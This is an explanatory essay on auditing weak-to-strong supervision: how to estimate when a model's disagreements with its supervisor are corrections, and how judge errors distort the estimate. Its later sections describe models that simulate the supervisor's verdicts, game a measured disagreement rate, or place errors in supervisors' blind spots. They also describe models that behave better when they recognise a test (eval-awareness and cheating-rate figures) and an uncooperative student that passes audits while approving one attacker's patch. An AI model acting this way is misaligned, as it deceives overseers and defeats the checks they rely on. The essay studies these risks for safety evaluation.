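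Such mistakes occur in published benchmarks. When engineers reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, the main problem they chose most often for 9.4% of its tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. They found that label errors had been hiding real failures, including failures by leading models on elementary math problems.

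### Disagreements between AI and radiologists

Medical imaging provides larger samples, and the share of disagreements that are genuine corrections varies even more. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with radiologists' reports on 25,104 chest X-rays and found 5,289 discrepancies. An external radiologist reviewed all of them in less than five hours and judged that in 47 (0.9%) the report had missed a clinically relevant finding. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports discrepancies in 546 of 650 scans. A thoracic radiologist reviewed them and agreed with the original report in all but two.

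These shares are low partly because of how the researchers defined a disagreement. The chest X-ray software flagged reports that used phrases such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing every finding. The lung study counted a difference in a nodule's recorded size or location as a disagreement. A developer who compares long written answers could have the same problem, because many differences in wording would count as disagreements even though neither answer was wrong.

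With a yes-or-no question, the AI can do much better. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. The AI was the same in each comparison, so q also depends on the supervisor's ability. If the developer measured q against the programmer, she couldn't assume it would be the same against a more experienced reviewer.

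*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* gives enough figures to test the formula for the gain. The AI and radiologists who could consult it disagreed on 144 of 1,143 possible fractures. The AI was right on 1,075 of the 1,143 and the radiologists on 1,067. If each case has only two possible answers, the AI was right in 76 disagreements and the radiologists in 68, which gives q = 53% and a gain of 0.7 points. In a larger collection with the same rates, a gain estimated from a sample of 100 disagreements would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, too large to show which was more accurate.

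### When the judge makes mistakes

The examples so far have treated the experts' verdicts as the truth, but *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes a more cautious approach. When a new laboratory test disagreed with an established one on 86 results, a third test matched the new one in 64% of them. The researchers did not change any results based on the third test, because it can also be wrong.

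Suppose the experts choose the wrong side in a random 30% of disagreements. If the true correction share is 80%, they side with the model in 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62% of cases, and the estimated gain falls from 12 points to 4.8. If the developer knows the experts' error rate, e, she can undo this with the earlier correction for random label errors, q = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e), which gives 0.32/0.40 = 80%. However, dividing by 0.40 magnifies the chance error. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the gain is 4.9 points, compared with 1.6 for perfect judges, even if she knows e exactly.

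Judges may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let s be the share of real corrections that the judge accepts and c the share of new errors that the judge rejects. Then

**q = (observed share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The paper estimates s and c from a calibration set that people have also labeled, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set.

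The calibration set can require many human labels. In one published example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers (s = 0.9), rejects 70% of wrong ones (c = 0.7), and approves 30% of all answers. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows in proportion to 1/(s + c − 1)², so the number of labels needed rises quickly as the judge gets closer to guessing. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes s + c = 1, because a judge that accepts new errors as often as corrections gives no information about q, the share of disagreements that are corrections.

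Lee and colleagues show that their correction can stay unbiased when the calibration data differ from the data in use, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. For the correction to stay unbiased on the programmer's patches, q may change but s and c must stay the same. Both s and c can easily change when the judge's mistakes depend on who gave each answer or how they defended it.

Suppose the developer saves money by asking the programmer to review her own disagreements with the model. She misjudged 30% of patches in earlier tests, so the developer sets e to 30%. But when she reviews her own disagreements, she favors her first answer. She recognizes all of the model's new errors, since she was right in those cases, but admits her own mistake in only 40% of the corrections. She therefore sides with the model in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of disagreements. The first formula then gives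 q = 5% instead of the true 80%, and a true gain of 12 points becomes an estimated loss of 18. The second formula would give the right answer with s = 40% and c = 100%, but to learn those rates the developer would need someone else to judge a sample of the same disagreements.

Using other judges and hiding the source of each answer reduces this risk. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two senior radiologists independently reviewed each finding that the AI flagged, without knowing who had written the original report. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, gave its reviewers both the original report and the AI's output, which could have influenced them. In the physics audit, reviewers saw an AI's preliminary review, and the researchers did not measure its effect. The engineers who reviewed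 SWE-Bench Pro formed their own judgment before seeing the AI's analysis.

Having two people judge each case also reveals some of their mistakes. Two physics reviewers assigned different causes to 56 of the 196 rejected answers that both reviewed, or 29%. At least one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate across the 196 answers was at least 14%. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on 76% of the disputed examples before discussing them, which implies an average error rate of at least 12%.

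Hiding the source doesn't help if the judge favors the more persuasive side. Suppose the developer measured s = 90% and c = 70% on disagreements with an earlier model. A new model writes more convincing explanations, so the judge now rejects only 30% of its new errors instead of 70%. If the new model's true correction share is 50%, it is no more accurate than the programmer, but the judge sides with it in 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 80% of disagreements. The second formula, with the old rates, gives q = 83%, which makes the model appear 13 points more accurate than the programmer.

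*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines this use of one set of judge error rates for several models, and finds that the corrected comparison can favor the wrong model under some conditions. The developer could avoid the problem by measuring s and c again for each new model. But that requires reliable verdicts on a sample of the new model's disagreements, which she can't get for patches no judge can check.

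## When the student predicts its supervisor or responds to the measurement

If experts find a correction share q of 80% in an audit, that figure applies to one student on one set of patches. The figure can become wrong if the student learns to predict the programmer's verdicts instead of judging the code, or if the developer starts rewarding whatever she measures. It can also be wrong from the start if the student behaves differently when it expects someone to check its work.

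### Predicting the verdict instead of judging the patch

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone tampers with a camera so that everything looks fine, the model may have information about the tampering that people watching the picture lack. A truthful model would report the tampering. A "human simulator" would instead predict what a person looking at the picture would believe and give that as its answer.

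In the same way, a student could learn to call a patch flawed when it is flawed, or when the programmer would call it flawed. Suppose she labels 10,000 patches and gets 3,000 wrong. A perfectly truthful student contradicts the 3,000 wrong labels, while a perfect simulator of the programmer contradicts none, so training on her labels favors the simulator. Even if the developer removed all the wrong labels, the two students would fit the rest equally well. The labels alone never favor the truthful student, so something else must favor it, such as what the model learned earlier or which rule is easier to learn.

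The two students give different answers only where the programmer is wrong. A student that switches from answering truthfully to simulating the programmer therefore repeats the programmer's errors instead of correcting them, and D falls from 30% to zero. A developer who knows that the programmer makes mistakes would notice this drop.

A student that predicts the verdicts of the experts who audit it is harder to detect. Suppose the experts judge 90% of long patches correctly, and the programmer also misjudges every patch they get wrong. A student that gives the experts' verdicts disagrees with her on 20% of patches. The experts side with the student in all of these disagreements and also approve every answer it shares with her. The audit puts the student's accuracy at 100%, when it is really 90%, and the programmer's at 80% instead of 70%.

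A developer might be able to recognize a simulator by looking inside it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a strategy based on the idea that a simulator must do much of the reasoning a person would do. One version trains a second model to predict people's behavior from the first model's internal activations. If the second model predicts unusually well, the first may be a simulator. But a truthful model may also represent what people believe, so the test could raise false alarms.

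A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their strong models' activations, using true labels for several language tasks. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy when the strong model had no task training and 78% when it had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but reading them this way required true labels.

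### Why future models may copy more

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is evidence against the human simulator as the usual outcome. The researchers cite earlier work that similarly found that a model learning from another has surprising difficulty matching the other's predictions, even when it has enough capacity to do so.

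But they also say their results may be too optimistic, partly because their students had not learned to imitate small language models during pretraining. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, so they could reproduce a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could reproduce a small model's.

The other reason is that the students had probably seen human answers to similar questions in pretraining, so weak labels only had to bring out familiar knowledge. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text and could be harder to bring out. The experiment with AlexNet partly addresses this concern, since the students that outperformed it had learned from unlabeled pictures.

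*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (GreaterWrong, 2025), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, suggests how a student's copying of its supervisor's mistakes could fall at first and rise later as the student becomes more capable. The student may need to be far more capable than its supervisor to reproduce those mistakes exactly, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old game console to emulate it faithfully. With a wide enough gap and enough labels, the student should eventually manage it. If so, the trend that Burns and colleagues measured may not continue beyond the range of models they tested.

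The essay proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. Suppose the student gives odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% chance) that long patches are always flawed, and each label from the programmer that fits this rule doubles the odds. After ten such labels, the student is 98% sure of the rule. If each label instead had half the influence of the one before, any number of labels could multiply the odds by at most four, leaving the student about 17% sure. The limit would also restrict what the student learns from the programmer's correct labels, so the developer must decide in advance how much total influence her labels should have. The essay's author doesn't expect the proposal to make superhuman performance, or reliable performance on new kinds of data, more likely.

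### When the disagreement rate becomes a target

A developer can also spoil her own measurement. Suppose the programmer is right on 700 of 1,000 patches. The student disagrees with the programmer on 200 of them, and an audit finds that 160 of the disagreements are corrections and 40 are new errors. The student is therefore right on 820 patches.

The developer then retrains the student to agree with the programmer more often. Her systematic mistakes are easy to learn, so 120 corrections become shared errors, while only 10 new errors disappear. Alternatively, the developer rewards the student for confidently contradicting her, hoping for more corrections. The student makes 30 more corrections but also 150 more new errors. The table compares each student's true accuracy with the accuracy the developer would calculate from the new D and the old q of 80%.

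| Student | D | Corrections | New errors | True q | Accuracy calculated with the old q | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% | 82.0% | 82% |
| Rewarded for agreement | 7% | 40 | 30 | 57% | 74.2% | 71% |
| Rewarded for confident disagreement | 38% | 190 | 190 | 50% | 92.8% | 70% |

The last student appears to be the best and is actually no better than the programmer.

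Choosing among students that are already trained can do the same damage. With q fixed at 80%, each extra percentage point of disagreement adds 0.6 points to the estimated accuracy, so a developer who picks the student with the highest estimate picks the one that disagrees with the programmer most.

Auditing every candidate gives each one its own q, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high. Suppose ten students are all 82% accurate, and the developer checks a separate sample of 100 disagreements for each. The standard error of each estimate is 1.6 points, as before, so the highest of the ten will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Auditing the winner again on a new sample removes this bias.

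Optimization is more dangerous when another model searches for outputs that the student wrongly approves. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate their reward models were, not whether they would stay accurate when used to train a chatbot. Suppose the student wrongly approves a flawed patch 1% of the time, and a coding model writes 100 flawed versions of a patch and submits any that the student approves. If the student's mistakes on the versions are independent, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one, even though an audit of ordinary patches would have found an error rate of only 1%.

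Burns and colleagues also list properties of a good student that a developer may be able to measure without true labels. The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, its answers should be consistent, and getting those answers shouldn't require large changes to the model. A developer could plausibly train for these properties, but once a student is trained to be consistent, its consistency is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

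### Mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

Training a student toward two conflicting goals can shift its mistakes to cases where its supervisor is unlikely to detect them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used weak models to train stronger ones to choose the less harmful of two responses. They trained one version of each student on this goal alone. Other versions also had a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for harmful choices or a second set of examples that favored helpful responses.

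The researchers then looked at the test cases that the first version got right and a conflicted version got wrong. To find out what each model knew, they used copies of the supervisor and the strong model trained on true labels. A model "knew" a case if it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their measure is

**deception score = newly wrong cases that only the strong model knew / all newly wrong cases**

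In the first set of experiments, the scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model, GPT-2-Base. A score of 0.5 means that half of the added mistakes were in cases that the strong model could answer correctly and the supervisor couldn't. An audit of only the cases the supervisor could answer correctly would miss all of these mistakes.

Scores rose as the gap in ability widened, partly because a stronger model knows more cases that its supervisor doesn't. But in the comparison that Yang and colleagues plotted, the score grew faster than the share of such cases. Results were similar when students saw only which response the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was. Scores fell when the supervisor trained a medium-sized model that then trained the strongest one, but much of the problem remained. Using only the supervisor's correct, confident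 labels did not help.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the score measures only where mistakes occur, not why. A weak label that gives 55% to one response pulls the student less strongly than one that gives 95%, so a conflicting reward will change the uncertain cases first, even if the student has no representation of what its supervisor knows. The researchers saw a similar pattern without a conflicting goal and acknowledge that it may reflect a larger share of wrong labels in those cases. The audit would be too favorable whatever the cause.

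### Students that recognize a check

A student that can tell which of its answers someone will check could give its best answers there and different ones elsewhere. Suppose experts can judge 30% of the disagreements and find that 80% of those are corrections. The correction share among all disagreements is then

**q = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × (correction share among the rest)**

which can be anything from 24% to 94%. With D at 20%, the student could be 10.4 points less accurate than the programmer or 17.6 points more accurate. Checking more of the judgeable cases makes the 80% more precise but doesn't narrow this range. Hiding the true labels for the hardest checkable patches, as in the easy-to-hard tests, doesn't solve the problem either, because a student may still recognize those patches as ones that people can check.

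Current models often consider whether they are in a test. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. In the technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

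A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas a model hiding bad behavior would do better in them. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gaps between evaluation and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

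Another model did behave better when told it was being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

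If a student's new errors changed as much, an audit would be badly wrong. Suppose new errors normally make up 34% of its disagreements, but only 7% when it expects a check. With D at 20%, the developer would measure a gain of 17.2 points over the programmer, when the usual gain is 6.4.

Anthropic also looked inside its models for effects of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and a developer needs both estimates to correct an audit.

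None of these tests involved a student disagreeing with the weak supervisor that had trained it. They make it plausible that q would differ between checked and unchecked cases, but they don't show by how much.

### Testing against an uncooperative student

Some safety researchers argue that weak-to-strong methods can't pass an adversarial evaluation, in which a testing team replaces the student with one built to defeat the method. Suppose the team's student gives the same answers as a good student on every short patch, which experts can check. On long patches, both students disagree with the programmer 20% of the time, but the team's student does so only where she is right. Its accuracy on long patches is 50%, compared with 82% for a good student whose correction share is 80%. The developer sees the same D and the same audit results for both. Further training on the checkable patches wouldn't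 help, because the team's student already answers them as well as the good one.

By contrast, a method that strengthens the supervisor can sometimes pass. If the programmer has an AI assistant that points out flaws, the team can submit the most deceptive patches it can produce and count how many she catches. That test doesn't rely on the student's good behavior, whereas weak-to-strong training does, because its purpose is to get right answers that the supervisor can't supply.

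Defenders of audits reply that most errors are not strategic. A student makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching if it has learned the programmer's distrust of long patches, relies on a misleading cue, or has trained for too long. Audits can find such mistakes wherever experts can judge the answers. And if most of the disagreements that experts check are new errors, the developer shouldn't let the student overrule the programmer, whatever the cause. The results from Hsu and Arnesen give this side some support, because although the models behaved differently in tests than in use, the difference didn't make them look safer.

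Both arguments are sound, but they concern different risks. One proposal is to assess each method twice, once assuming that the model is not trying to defeat it and once assuming that it is, and to weight the results by how likely each assumption seems. The developer might think there is a 5% chance that her student is uncooperative, in which case all its unchecked disagreements would be new errors. Her expected q for those disagreements would then fall only from 80% to 76%.

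That average can hide the most serious risk, because an uncooperative student can choose which mistakes to make. It could judge 999 of 1,000 long patches correctly and wrongly approve the remaining one, which gives an attacker control of the system. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, and nearly all its disagreements with the programmer would be corrections.
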